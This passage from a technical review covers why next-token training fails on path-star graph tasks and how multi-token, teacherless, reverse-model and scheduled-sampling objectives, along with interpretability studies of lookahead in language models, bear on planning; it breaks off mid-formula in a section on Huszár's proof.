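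Looking up an edge is easy to learn, so the loss on 1 and 8 soon falls to almost zero and the network stops learning from them, which leaves only the loss on 5. A model that divides its probability equally between 3 and 5 has a loss of log 2 (0.693 nats). With d arms, the remaining loss is log d (derived here).

That loss could in principle teach the model to trace the arm backwards. But the first node comes out right only if every backward step is right, so a partly correct procedure predicts it no better than a guess, and the gradient gives little guidance. Bachmann and Nagarajan estimate that if each of l steps could be any of C operations, a blind search has C^l combinations to try, or 10,000 for four steps and ten operations. They acknowledge a gap in this argument: every step in a path-star graph is the same operation, so a network biased toward repeating one operation would have only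 C possibilities to test.

They trained a small transformer and a small Mamba model (a network that doesn't use attention) from scratch, and fine-tuned GPT-2 large, an older pretrained model, using 200,000 graphs for each. Although the models fitted their training graphs perfectly, they did no better on new graphs than picking an arm at random. They found the whole path about 49% of the time with two arms, 19 to 20% with five and 8 to 10% with ten.

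In further tests, the researchers traced the error to the choice of first node. When given a random first node, the models followed its arm to the end almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal. When given the correct first node, they stayed accurate even on paths of 40 nodes, so small errors along the way were not the cause.

The researchers also removed the rest of the path and trained GPT-2 large to predict the first node alone. Its accuracy was still near chance, at 50.2% for two arms and 18.9% for five. The problem is therefore that the easy later nodes stop providing the training signal needed to learn the first node, not that they interfere with learning it.

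Writing the answer in reverse, as 8, 1, 5, 7, made the task easy for next-token training. Accuracy was above 96% in almost every case, although the two smaller models failed with 20 arms. The networks can evidently learn to trace an arm backwards when each step has its own target. A model that could write out the reversed path before answering would have the same advantage. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) avoids reinforcement learning in its star-graph tests because such training usually lets a model write out intermediate steps instead of planning internally.

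### Teacherless training

Bachmann and Nagarajan then removed the revealed path from the model's input. In teacherless training, a method that Monea and colleagues proposed in 2023 to speed up generation, identical placeholder tokens stand where the real answer would be. The targets are still the real answer. For a prompt p and an answer r₁, …, rₙ, the loss is

L = −Σᵢ log P(rᵢ | p, $, …, $),

where $ is the placeholder. In the small graph, the model has to predict 5, 1 and 8 from the prompt alone. The easiest is 8, because the prompt names it as the goal. Next comes 1, one backward step away, and then 5, one step further. Each target can teach a slightly longer version of the same search. When GPT-2 large trained on graphs with five arms, its accuracy did rise first on the nodes nearest the goal.

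The method worked only in some cases. The table gives the percentage of complete paths that each model got right, with path lengths that include the start node:

| Graph | Small transformer | GPT-2 large | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms, 5 nodes | 99.9 | 99.9 | 0.0 |
| 2 arms, 10 nodes | 0.0 | 98.8 | 0.0 |
| 2 arms, 20 nodes | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 5 arms, 5 nodes | 0.0 | 99.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 arms, 5 nodes | 0.0 | 97.8 | 0.0 |
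| 20 arms, 5 nodes | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

In most of the failures, the models could not fit even their training graphs. Without any revealed nodes, there is no easy way to start lowering the loss. GPT-2 large did best, but it was both larger and pretrained, so the experiment does not show whether size or pretraining mattered. On three-digit addition, a small transformer learned from fewer examples with teacherless training than with the standard method, though reversing the digits of the answer worked slightly better.

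Like independent heads, a teacherless model predicts each answer token without seeing the ones before it, so it can combine tokens that do not belong together. The path-star task does not reveal this weakness because each prompt has exactly one correct answer, so once a model has worked out the path, its tokens will be consistent with each other.

Other researchers have found similar results with different losses. In *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026), next-token training again did no better than guessing on graphs with five arms. Most of the diffusion models tested, which fill in hidden tokens over several passes, reached near-perfect accuracy, though individual runs sometimes failed. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that multi-token and joint prediction solved only some of the graph sizes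 tested, while its own method, training a network to predict its next internal state, solved them all.

### A proof that training can find the backward search

A multi-token loss can help even when the real path stays in the input. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, trained models with independent heads under ordinary teacher forcing and used only the first head to generate. On graphs with two arms of five nodes, a 16-million-parameter model with one extra head reached 100% accuracy after training on 500,000 examples. With next-token training, accuracy stayed at 50% regardless of the amount of data.

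The second head could help because it has to predict two tokens ahead without seeing the token in between. After reading the start node 7 in the small graph, it has to predict 1 without receiving 5. It cannot look up an edge from 5, but it can take one step back from the goal. Training the second head therefore favors learning, in the shared trunk, part of the search that the first head needs (derived here).

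Huang and colleagues proved how this can happen in a transformer with two attention layers, for graphs with two arms of three nodes. Leaving 9 and 1 out of the small graph gives such a case, with the arms 7→3→4 and 7→5→8. The prompt could then be these ten tokens:

3 4 7 5 5 8 7 3 8 7

The first eight tokens list the edges 3→4, 7→5, 5→8 and 7→3. The last two are the goal and the start, and the correct next token is 5.

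In the solution Huang and colleagues describe, the first layer makes the last position read the token before it, which is the goal, 8. At the 8 in the edge 5→8, the same layer also reads the preceding token, 5. The second layer then searches the edges for the goal, finds that 8, and retrieves the 5 stored there. The goal's own entry near the end of the prompt would also match, but the token before it is 3, the wrong answer, so a negative weight suppresses that match.

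Training reaches this solution because of what the researchers call gradient decoupling. In their simplified network, the second head reads only the first layer's output, so the gradient of its loss reaches the first layer without passing through the second layer, which is still untrained. The second head's target is the goal, which always sits one position before the end, so its loss trains the first layer to read the previous token. The first head's loss can then train the second layer to search for a match.

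With next-token loss alone, the first layer receives its gradient only through the untrained second layer, which initially gives all ten positions equal weight. The target, 5, appears among the edges but never directly before the last position. The researchers prove that training then shifts the first layer's attention from the previous token to earlier ones, which moves it away from the solution.

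The proof makes many simplifying assumptions. The network has only attention layers, and the first layer can use only the distance between positions, not which tokens they contain. The first layer trains, then stays fixed while the second trains. The most important assumption is that the second head reads only the first layer. In the design of Gloeckle and colleagues, every head reads the output of the whole trunk, so its gradient passes through all the layers. Huang and colleagues chose the restriction after seeing a similar structure in trained models, and found matching attention patterns in a standard eight-layer transformer on larger graphs. This makes the mechanism plausible in ordinary networks, but the proof does not show that their training has to produce it.

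The graph's size also matters. With three nodes per arm, the second head can copy its target at the crucial position from the prompt, because that target is the goal. With longer arms, the model has to find the target node (derived here). The solution also covers only the difficult step, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves an error when applied unchanged to the final token.

### Trees, arithmetic and logic puzzles

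Huang and colleagues tested whether the extra heads do more than block the edge lookup by replacing the arms with a binary tree. Every node on the way to the goal branches in two, so the previous node no longer determines the next one. Next-token models now improved with more data and more parameters, but models with extra heads still did better in most settings, especially when data or parameters were scarce.

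Two harder puzzles gave very different results. In Countdown, the model has to combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. In 3-SAT, it has to set a list of variables to true or false so that a logical formula holds. An early choice in either puzzle can make the rest impossible. The table shows the percentage of test puzzles solved:

| Tokens predicted at each position | Countdown | 3-SAT |
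|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.27 | 10.40 |
| 2 | 60.36 | 28.17 |
| 3 | 63.20 | 69.50 |
| 4 | 62.09 | 63.10 |
| 5 | 62.75 | 82.83 |
| 6 | 63.17 | 82.00 |
| 7 | 64.93 | 87.47 |

The gain from multi-token prediction is very large on 3-SAT but under five percentage points on Countdown, even with seven predictions. A single extra prediction made practically no difference on Countdown. Knowing that a task requires planning ahead is evidently not enough to predict how much it will benefit.

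Larger problems can also cancel the advantage. *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (2025) found that predicting extra tokens helped on the harder routes through random graphs, but a model predicting two tokens got worse as the graphs grew. On graphs with 300 nodes, it outperformed a model trained on next-token prediction only after the researchers enlarged its internal representations.

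### Is the next-token objective to blame?

Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, reproduced the original failure and then changed how the prompt presents the graph. Next-token training succeeded in all 11 runs at every size from two to five arms when the question came first and each arm's edges were kept together in order. It never succeeded when the edges were fully shuffled, even with the question first. Frydenlund later noticed that keeping an arm intact makes the task trivial, because its first node is always the same distance before the goal in the list. This weakens the initial interpretation that the presentation of the graph was the obstacle.

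Stronger evidence comes from *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025), which keeps the edges shuffled. Small next-token models still failed on the standard task, even with only nine nodes. They could learn small graphs after any of several modest changes, such as hiding some of the revealed answer, training on graphs of mixed sizes, or having the question name a random node on the arm instead of always naming the last one.

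With the last change, the question for the small graph might name 1 instead of 8, so the first node of the answer is only one step back. Training on such cases teaches the model a step that it can repeat when the target is further away. The model still receives the real path during training and can still look up edges from it, so the Clever Hans cheat cannot fully explain the original failure. Frydenlund argues that the original training lacked smaller versions of the same problem.

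Frydenlund also doubts that the difficulty is planning. In one test, models had to pair the first and last node of every arm before answering, a step that requires no choice between arms. They learned to identify the nodes and put them in order but usually failed to match them, and only 4 of 80 runs solved the task. Following a chain of edges through a shuffled list seems to be hard in itself.

None of these remedies kept working as the graphs grew. Under conditions closer to the original experiment, the random-node change succeeded in only 3 of 20 runs. The results still refute the claim that teacher forcing cannot learn the task, though Bachmann and Nagarajan had allowed that special workarounds might exist.

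The two explanations overlap considerably. Frydenlund lists predicting several future tokens among the remedies, because the model must predict a later target without seeing the node next to it, which requires searching over more than one edge. An extra head therefore trains the model on smaller problems from the same data. The binary trees also fit this account, since each step towards the goal leaves a smaller tree with the same kind of choice (derived here).

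Researchers disagree mainly about other tasks. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that a model trained on stories learns to resolve a plot from the events already written, but never learns to prepare the resolution in advance. Frydenlund expects the problem to be much weaker in complex tasks, because small changes are enough to remove it. Ordinary text contains problems of many sizes, which favors Frydenlund's view, but none of their experiments tested it on stories.

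### Originality in open-ended tasks

In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) looked for a milder failure, in which a model trained on next-token prediction learns a task but needs more data. Each of their four tasks has many correct answers, and the model has to produce new ones.

In the first task, the training data comes from a hidden graph of parents and children. Each example lists two children and then the parent they share. The researchers compare this to a pun such as "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The writer has to think of "sneakers" before choosing "shoes" and "spies".

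The simplest way to generate an example is to choose a parent, pick two of its children, and write the children before the parent. With 10 parents and 50 children each, a model needs to know only 500 parent-child links. Teacher forcing makes this approach harder to discover, because the model receives both children before it predicts the parent and can look up the parent they share. It then has to learn directly which child can follow which, and there are 10 × 50 × 49 = 24,500 ordered pairs (figures derived here).

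In the second task, the model must name three nodes that are all linked to one another in a hidden graph. In the other two, it writes a jumbled list of edges that must form a single circle or a single line. No token naturally comes first in these three tasks, so reordering the answer, which solved the path-star task, would not help.

The researchers scored each model by the share of its outputs that were valid, absent from the training data and different from one another. They trained Gemma, a pretrained model with 2 billion weights, on a mixture of next-token and teacherless loss. Its score was higher than with next-token training alone on all four tasks, and nearly five times as high on the two that use hidden graphs. The next-token models lost most of their points by copying training examples.

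The mixture and the ordinary token-by-token generation matter because a purely teacherless model would generate the children and the parent independently, so they would often not belong together (derived here).

A smaller GPT-2 model, with 86 million weights, gained little or nothing from teacherless training, although a diffusion model of similar size scored up to five times as high as a model trained on next-token prediction. The main results also depend on starting every example with a string of random characters, which gave the model a source of variety before it wrote anything. Without this string, Gemma produced almost no original answers. On news summaries, teacherless training made larger models' outputs only slightly more varied at the same quality, and not consistently across the two datasets.

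### Shortcuts that break the rules

Multi-token losses can also teach a model to skip steps. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with two routes, A→C→E and B→D→E. A very simple model used one table of weights to predict the next stop, then a second table to predict the following stop from that first prediction. With next-token loss alone, the model learned that C follows A. Adding a loss on the second stop also strengthened the move from A to D, which appears in neither route.

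D leads to E just as C does, so the loss on E does not distinguish between them. Its gradient passes back through the model's prediction of the next stop and strengthens both, so only the loss on that next stop favors C over D.

This gradient can change the next-token prediction, but it doesn't reward predictability. Suppose a model of this kind already knows what follows "s" and "a" in the small language, and computes its second prediction from its probabilities for the first token. If it gives "a" a probability of q, its average loss on the second token is −0.9 · log(0.01 · (1 − q)) − 0.1 · log q. This loss is lowest at q = 0.1, the true value (derived here), so training on the real second tokens keeps the model from shifting probability towards "a a". The shortcut arises where several first steps fit the same real outcome equally well.

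Transformers trained to find routes gave slightly less probability to legal moves when they were trained to predict four tokens instead of only the next one. The total probability of legal moves fell from 99.5% to 98.5% on a random graph and from 99.8% to 98.9% on an artificial street network. The probability of any particular illegal shortcut stayed near one in ten thousand.

Despite the shortcuts, the multi-token models produced valid routes slightly more often than the next-token model on a map of Manhattan based on taxi data. Routes were valid 99.3% of the time with next-token training, 99.7% when the model predicted four tokens, and 99.5% when it predicted eight. The multi-token models also recovered slightly better from forced detours, but they were worse at distinguishing different situations. On a test of whether a model allows a continuation in one place and rules it out in another,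 precision fell from 35.7% with next-token training to 29.3% with eight-token prediction.

Zhong and colleagues reduced the problem by giving the later predictions a second target. The network must still predict the right token, but the internal state behind each prediction must also resemble the state the network computes after reading the real steps in between. With four tokens, this raised the probability of legal moves to 99.0% on the random graph and 99.4% on the street network, still slightly below next-token training. As written, the added loss has no stop-gradient on the target state, so training can bring the two states together by changing either one.

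## Lookahead in ordinary language models, and what multi-token losses add

Next-token training fails on the path-star task because revealing the answer during training leaves the model too little to learn from. On ordinary text, however, models trained with next-token loss alone do prepare for later tokens to some degree. Researchers have measured this by blocking the training signal that rewards preparation, and by changing a model's internal states to see what it then writes. Any claim that a multi-token loss improves planning should be judged against what next-token training already achieves.

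### Cutting the gradient between positions

Wu and colleagues' "myopic training" blocks the gradient from later losses to earlier computation. Later positions still read the earlier states, but each position learns to compute only what helps its own prediction. The "myopia gap", the difference in loss between a myopic model and an ordinary one, estimates how much pre-caching reduces the loss.

The first test of the method was an artificial task that should require pre-caching. At every position, the network receives a random number x and a switch. The correct output is x if the switch is off, and the sum of sin(10x) over the ten preceding positions if it is on. The sine of the current number is useless at its own position, but a small two-layer network can't easily compute ten sines at once when the switch is on.

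With ordinary training, the network learned to compute each sine as the number arrived. Its error, scaled by how often the switch was on, ranged from 0.003 to 0.096. Myopic networks had errors between 0.97 and 1.26 on the same scale, where a network that always outputs zero has an error of 1.26. Ordinary training kept its advantage even when the switch was on only 1% of the time, which meant that about nine in ten of the sines never became useful.

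The gap was much smaller on real text. Wu and colleagues trained several versions of GPT-2, each with 124 million weights, on 4.6 million web passages of 64 tokens:

| Version | Loss on unseen text |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Myopic, but reading the states of the finished ordinary model | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

Access to earlier positions lowers the ordinary model's loss by 2.05, and the myopic model gets 1.93 of that reduction, or 94% (derived here). Most of what later positions use is therefore breadcrumbs, information that earlier positions computed for their own predictions anyway. The third version reads states that another model has prepared, so it can use all its capacity on the current token. Its loss is only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's, so the ordinary model gives up little accuracy by preparing for later tokens.

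The gap seems to grow with model size. Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion weights, and from 70 million upwards the myopic versions fell further behind as the models got larger. This test is less clean than the one on GPT-2, because both versions started from models that had already been trained in the ordinary way. In informal experiments at Conjecture, an AI safety company, myopic training reduced performance only slightly at 117 million weights and by more as models grew to 1.5 billion. The researchers published no figures and called the runs preliminary, so the evidence is weak.

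Wu and colleagues trained all their text models on 64 tokens at a time, so preparation over longer distances, such as setting up the end of a story, could not have affected the result.

### Looking for plans inside trained models

A gap in loss doesn't show what a model prepares for later tokens. In *Future Lens* (2023), Koyena Pal and colleagues showed that a single internal state of a next-token model can be used to predict several later tokens to some extent. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) point out in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that passing this test doesn't require planning, since a model that only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 would pass it. A state can also contain information that no later computation uses.

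Hanna and Ameisen therefore set two conditions for planning. A representation of a later word must cause the model to write that word, which they call forward planning. It must also cause the model to write earlier words that lead up to that word, which they call backward planning. For example, after "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", and deleting that representation may stop it from writing the name. This would not be backward planning, because the model would write "is" next whatever the capital.

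One simple test of lookahead uses sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". Among Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the two smallest always chose "a", while the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the sentences that needed it.

To find the cause, the researchers used transcoders, extra networks that break a model's activity into features, each ideally responding to one concept. Deleting the features related to "accountant" made a correct "an" less likely. Strengthening them in models that had failed made "an" much more likely. Neither change had much effect where the answer was "a", the more common article. This is good causal evidence of lookahead, but only one word ahead. Next-token training fully rewards this lookahead, since the noun determines whether the next token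 should be "a" or "an".

Researchers can use rhymes to test for lookahead over longer distances. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When they altered the model's features for "rabbit", both the rhyming word and the words leading up to it changed. By Hanna and Ameisen's definition, this is planning in both directions.

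Open models have given more mixed results. Hanna and Ameisen found that larger Qwen3 models rhymed more than half the time and often identified a rhyme in advance, but seldom shaped the rest of the line around it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the rhyming word from a model's internal state at the line break. In the largest model of each family, these probes did clearly better than probes on the first word of the new line. On ordinary text, similar probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

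Ma and Rui then replaced the state at the line break with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of the completions switched to the new rhyme, but they tested only five pairs of prompts, and the rate varied from 40 to 90% between pairs. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the replacement had almost no effect, even though probes could detect the rhyme in that state. These two models changed their rhyme only when Ma and Rui replaced the state at the last word of the first line. A model can attend to that word when it needs a rhyme, so this result does not require a plan.

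*What's the plan?* (2026) is more positive. It covers 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and reports that pushing their internal states towards a different rhyme changed both the rhyme and the words before it. The findings are consistent if models can write towards a goal that a researcher inserts more easily than they can form one themselves. Similarly, the models Hanna and Ameisen studied seldom planned couplets unaided, but showed some planning in prose when the researchers strengthened the features for a chosen word.

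These studies examine finished models, so they can't separate the effect of the training loss from that of size, data or later tuning. *Beyond Multi-Token Prediction* (Mahajan, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) even lists Qwen-3 among the systems that use a multi-token loss. *Internal Planning in Language Models* compares next-token and multi-token losses by measuring how much a model's computation before each output reveals about its later tokens. This information faded steadily with distance in text from an artificial grammar, but in a task that required finding a long path, it stayed high for both kinds of model. The measurement shows that the information was present, but not that it shaped the words in between.

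### Why extra heads may favor consequential tokens

Gloeckle and colleagues argue that a multi-token loss gives more weight to "choice points", tokens that determine much of what follows. Their information formula counts the mutual information of two neighbouring tokens twice, but they also have a more direct argument. Suppose a model predicts n tokens from each position, and one token in the text is a choice that makes the next few tokens hard to predict until it has been made. Then n(n + 1)/2 loss terms depend on that choice, compared with n for a token without consequences. With four prediction heads, that is 10 terms compared with 4.

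The small language shows where the extra weight comes from. Suppose a word near the start of the document now reveals whether the text will be a story. A next-token model that learns to use this clue lowers its loss by 0.325 nats, because it no longer has to guess between "s" and "a". A model with two independent heads gets that reduction three times, for a total of 0.975 nats: when its first head predicts the choice, when its second head predicts the choice from one position earlier, and when its second head predicts the token after the choice. If the clue instead settled an equally uncertain choice between two synonyms, with no effect on the token after it, the two-head model would lower its loss by only 0.650 nats. The ratio is 1.5, which matches the counting argument for two heads (derived here).

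The same calculation gives a different result for DeepSeek-V3's chained module, which receives the real "s" or "a" before it predicts the following token, so the clue does not help it predict that token. The saving is 0.650 nats in both cases, and the consequential choice gets no extra weight (derived here). But DeepSeek-V3's developers also reported better scores from their module, so choice points cannot fully explain the benefits of multi-token training.

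Even with independent heads, all the extra weight comes from the later heads' losses. The first head, which generates the text, improves only if the trunk learns something from those losses that it would have learned more slowly or not at all from next-token loss alone.

### Gains and losses by size and task

Gloeckle and colleagues trained models of six sizes on code and tested them on two sets of short programming problems, MBPP and HumanEval. The table gives the percentage of problems that a model solved with a single attempt, after training to predict one token or four:

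| Weights (billions) | MBPP, one | MBPP, four | HumanEval, one | HumanEval, four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 0.6 | 4.7 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| 1.3 | 6.8 | 7.4 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 11.1 | 12.7 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| 6.7 | 23.9 | 26.0 | 12.8 | 13.8 |
| 13 | 26.0 | 30.5 | 14.1 | 15.8 |

The extra heads hurt the two smallest models and helped most of the larger ones. The two largest models also trained on more than twice as much text, so size wasn't the only difference. But the four smallest all trained on the same amount, and the effect on both tests changed from harmful to helpful between 0.6 and 1.3 billion weights.

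Predicting further ahead soon stopped helping. In models with 7 billion weights, the MBPP score rose from 30.0% when they were trained to predict one token to 33.8% with four, then fell to 30.7% with eight. The best distance varied somewhat by test, and six tokens worked best on a harder set of programming problems. Byte-level models gained much more, rising from 19.3% with one byte to 32.3% with eight, but scored only 23.0% with 32 bytes. Eight bytes of that training text correspond to about three ordinary tokens (derived here), so the useful horizon was a few tokens in both cases, far shorter than a line of a couplet.

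Results on ordinary language were weaker. On multiple-choice tests, a 7-billion-parameter model that predicted two tokens matched the next-token model, and one that predicted four did slightly worse. Multi-token prediction improved summaries a little, raising their average overlap with reference summaries by about 0.5 points out of 100 after 200 billion training tokens and by about 0.3 after 500 billion. On GSM8K's school math problems, the two-token model beat the next-token model after 200 billion tokens but did worse after 500 billion, while the four-token model did worse throughout.

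Mahajan and colleagues found a similar split in models with 8 billion weights trained on 1 trillion tokens. One extra independent head raised the share of problems solved within 16 attempts from 47.8% to 54.1% on HumanEval+, an extended version of HumanEval, but lowered it from 71.6% to 67.8% on GSM8K. The two papers share two authors, so they are not fully independent, but the later one used different data and a much longer training run.

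Gloeckle and colleagues suggest that the extra loss helps a model form certain circuits early but hinders it once they exist. They tested this with induction, the ability to complete a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. Small models trained on children's stories had to finish invented two-token names that had already appeared in the story. Two-token training greatly helped models with 30 million weights or fewer, but the advantage was gone at 100 million. It also disappeared at all but the two smallest sizes when the researchers used better training text, from which models learned the skill without the extra loss.

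This explanation fits the reversal on GSM8K, but the researchers did not look for the relevant circuits in those larger models. The explanation also does not require a lasting improvement in planning, because once a model can recognise a repeated name, completing it is an ordinary next-token problem.

Another experiment tested more directly whether multi-token training makes a model better at computing in advance. The researchers gave small models algebra problems with extra blank tokens before the answer, which gave the models additional computation they could use to start on the solution. Models trained with a multi-token loss did better overall, and changing the loss helped more than tripling the model's size. But their lead did not clearly grow when the blanks were added, and it should have grown if they were better at computing in advance. Adding spaces and line breaks to programming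 prompts also made little difference.

The benchmark gains are therefore evidence that the models are better for some purposes, but not that they plan better. Writing a correct program can involve planning, but it also depends on knowledge and on skills like induction, and a single score combines them all. A direct test would be to train two large models that differ only in their loss, then alter their internal states to compare how far ahead each plans a word or rhyme.

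### Changing when the extra losses apply

If extra predictions mainly help a model form useful circuits, the model may not need them throughout training. Aynetdinov and Akbik tested two schedules for small models. Their forward curriculum starts with next-token prediction and gradually adds heads, while their reverse curriculum starts with several heads and removes them. The forward curriculum helped the models benefit from the extra heads and kept those heads usable for drafting. The reverse curriculum produced better next-token predictions and text, but its extra heads no longer sped up generation.

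Gloeckle and colleagues saw a similar pattern on a set of competition programming problems. The best results came from training a model to predict four tokens and then fine-tuning it to predict only the next one. Adding four-token prediction to Llama 2 after its initial training brought no significant improvement. These results favor using multi-token loss early in training, but they don't show what the model learns from it.

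### Changing what the extra head predicts

Exact tokens several places ahead are often unpredictable, so a loss on them may be mostly noise. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* proposes an easier target, training one extra output layer to rank vocabulary entries by how soon they will appear. It reports better overall scores on standard language tests than either next-token or ordinary multi-token training, with models of up to 7 billion parameters. The target covers only which words are coming soon, so a better score does not imply that the model has computed how they fit together.

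Mahajan and colleagues tested how far ahead a single extra head can usefully predict. When the head predicted a token chosen at random from the next 4, 12 or 32, scores fell as the window grew. On GSM8K, the ordinary extra head scored 67.8%, while the random-token versions scored 63.9%, 62.1% and 59.8%, respectively. The researchers then had the head predict a summary of the text ahead instead of a single token.

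The simplest summary lists the tokens that occur in the next 12 or 100 positions, without their order. A model trained to predict it solved a path-star graph task that ordinary multi-token prediction failed even with four extra heads, which is evidence of better lookahead on that task. On real text, training with a 100-token window gave a GSM8K score of 71.4%, about the same as next-token training, but lowered the score on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, from 73.6% to 66.2%. A long list of upcoming tokens includes many that are irrelevant to the current prediction.

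The second kind of summary tries to leave those words out. The researchers train a separate model that reads text from right to left and predicts each token from everything after it. Its internal state just before that prediction becomes the target for the forward model's extra head, with a loss equal to the squared distance between the two:

L = L_next + ‖A(x₁, …, xₜ) − r(xₜ₊₂, …, x_T)‖².

A is the output of the extra head, and r is the state of the reverse model. Both models read real text. The gradient of the added term trains the forward model's trunk to contain information about text far ahead.

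In the small language, the reverse model predicts the first token from the second. All 100 story tokens lead to the same answer, "s", so the model's state only needs to distinguish them from "a". Using this state as the target would keep that distinction and drop the 4.605 nats of uncertainty about which story token comes next. With squared distance, the best output for the extra head is the average of the possible states, here nine parts story to one part "a" (derived here). Real reverse models may keep more detail than their predictions need.

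The table compares the methods at 8 billion weights. The figures are percentages of problems solved, within 16 attempts for code and math and in one attempt for the two ARC tests:

| Test | Next token only | One extra token | Chained extra token | Reverse-model summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 65.7 | 67.2 | 67.8 | 68.3 |
| HumanEval+ | 47.8 | 54.1 | 52.6 | 54.1 |
| GSM8K | 71.6 | 67.8 | 70.4 | 70.5 |
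| MATH | 34.2 | 30.9 | 33.5 | 35.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | 53.1 | 55.2 | 42.6 | 55.9 |
| ARC-Easy | 71.8 | 73.6 | 61.7 | 76.6 |

The reverse-model summary did best or tied for best on everything except GSM8K, but its lead over next-token training on MATH was smaller than the reported margin of error. It also requires a second model of the same size, which roughly doubles the compute, and the researchers did not compare it with a next-token model given the same total budget. At 3 billion weights, its code scores were nearly the same as with next-token training, and the chained module did better on most tests. The benefit may grow with model size, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

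On an artificial task with several unrelated groups of items, models trained with the reverse summary learned faster than models trained only to predict the next token, while the word list stopped helping once there were more than six groups. All the models eventually learned to write perfectly consistent sequences, so the methods differed on this task only in how fast the models learned.

Future targets seem most useful when text is scarce. Mahajan and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter models on 50 billion tokens, repeated 20 times, and every method with a future target beat next-token training on average. Gloeckle and colleagues' results with repeated data are less encouraging. Their four-token model's lead on MBPP shrank from 3.8 to 2.4 points when training increased from just under one pass over the data to four. That change also made training five times as long, so repetition may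 not have been the cause.

### Placing future tokens in the text

A different approach keeps the next-token loss and changes the training documents. Thankaraj and colleagues (2025) copy part of the later text to an earlier point in the document and enclose it in special markers. The model learns to write a goal first and then a passage that leads to it. At generation time, a user can supply the goal or let the model write one. The researchers reported improvements on planning, algorithmic reasoning and story writing.

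In the small language, such a document might give the second token in advance, followed by the usual pair. The average loss on the inserted token is 4.470 nats, and the loss on the two tokens after it is zero because the second token determines the first, so the total is the same as before. A model that writes its own goals would choose "a" 10% of the time, its true frequency, so this method does not favor the dull pair either (derived here).

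Writing the goal into the context first changes the order in which the model makes its decisions. An accurate next-token predictor then has to choose earlier words that fit the goal, which is backward planning in Hanna and Ameisen's sense. Researchers can test this without looking inside the network by replacing the written goal and checking whether the passage changes to match. Success would show that a model can follow a plan in its context, but not that it forms better plans when no goal appears in the text.

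## Continuing from the model's own words while being graded on real text

The losses described so far take their context from real documents, sometimes with blanks in place of the answer, but during generation the model continues from text it wrote itself. Several training methods therefore let the model write part of the context while keeping real text as the target. The model cannot make the target easier by writing predictable text, because the target is fixed. However, the real text may no longer fit what the model has written.

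### Contexts missing from the training data

If a teacher-forced model of the small language occasionally writes a first token that no document contains, its training does not determine what it should predict next. Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) argue in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* that early mistakes can grow quickly because they can take the network into internal states it never reached during training. Researchers call this mismatch between training and generation exposure bias.

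The obvious remedy is to train the model on text it generates. Mahajan and colleagues consider this compute-intensive and hard to run in parallel, and describe multi-token prediction as a practical compromise. Extra heads make the model rely less on the real tokens just before its target, but they do not expose it to its own mistakes.

### Scheduled sampling

Bengio and colleagues' method, scheduled sampling, goes through a training document one token at a time. The model predicts the next real token from the current context, and the usual loss applies. The program then adds the real token to the context with probability ε, and otherwise adds a token sampled from the model's own prediction. In either case, the next target is the next real token in the document.

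At first ε is close to 1, because an untrained model's samples are almost random. It then falls according to a schedule such as ε = k / (k + exp(i/k)), where i is the training step and k controls how fast ε falls. *Parallel Scheduled Sampling* (2019) points out that the method must process tokens in order, since each sampled token depends on the context before it. Training therefore loses the ability to process all tokens in parallel, which is the main computational advantage of teacher forcing in a transformer.

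Bengio and colleagues tested the method on image captions, using a recurrent network, which reads text one token at a time and carries an internal state forward. The method raised the BLEU-4 score, which measures overlap with human captions, from 28.8 with teacher forcing to 30.6. Replacing tokens with random words from the vocabulary raised the score to 29.2, so some of the gain came from noise in the context rather than practice with the model's own mistakes. Using only the model's own tokens as context throughout training lowered the score to 11.2.

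The experiments did not pass gradients back through the choice of sampled tokens. The model learned to predict real text after its own words, but the later losses did not train it to choose different words. Bengio and colleagues mention passing gradients through these choices as a possible extension.

### Huszár's proof

The real continuation was written to follow the real context, so it may not fit after the model's words. Suppose the training text is "he left yesterday", but the model's first word is "yesterday". If the program puts that word in the context in place of "he", the next targets are still "left" and "yesterday", so the loss encourages "yesterday left yesterday" (derived here).

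Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, proved that this conflict changes the ideal solution. His proof uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL[P ‖ Q], which is the average under P of the logarithm of P's probability divided by Q's. It is zero only when the two distributions are equal. Let P be the distribution of real text and Q the model. For two tokens, scheduled sampling minimizes, up to a constant,

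KL[P(x₁) ‖ Q(x₁)] + ε · E_{z∼P} KL[P(x₂ | z) ‖ Q(x₂ | z)] + (1 − ε) · E_{z∼Q} KL[P(x₂) ‖ Q(x₂ | z)],

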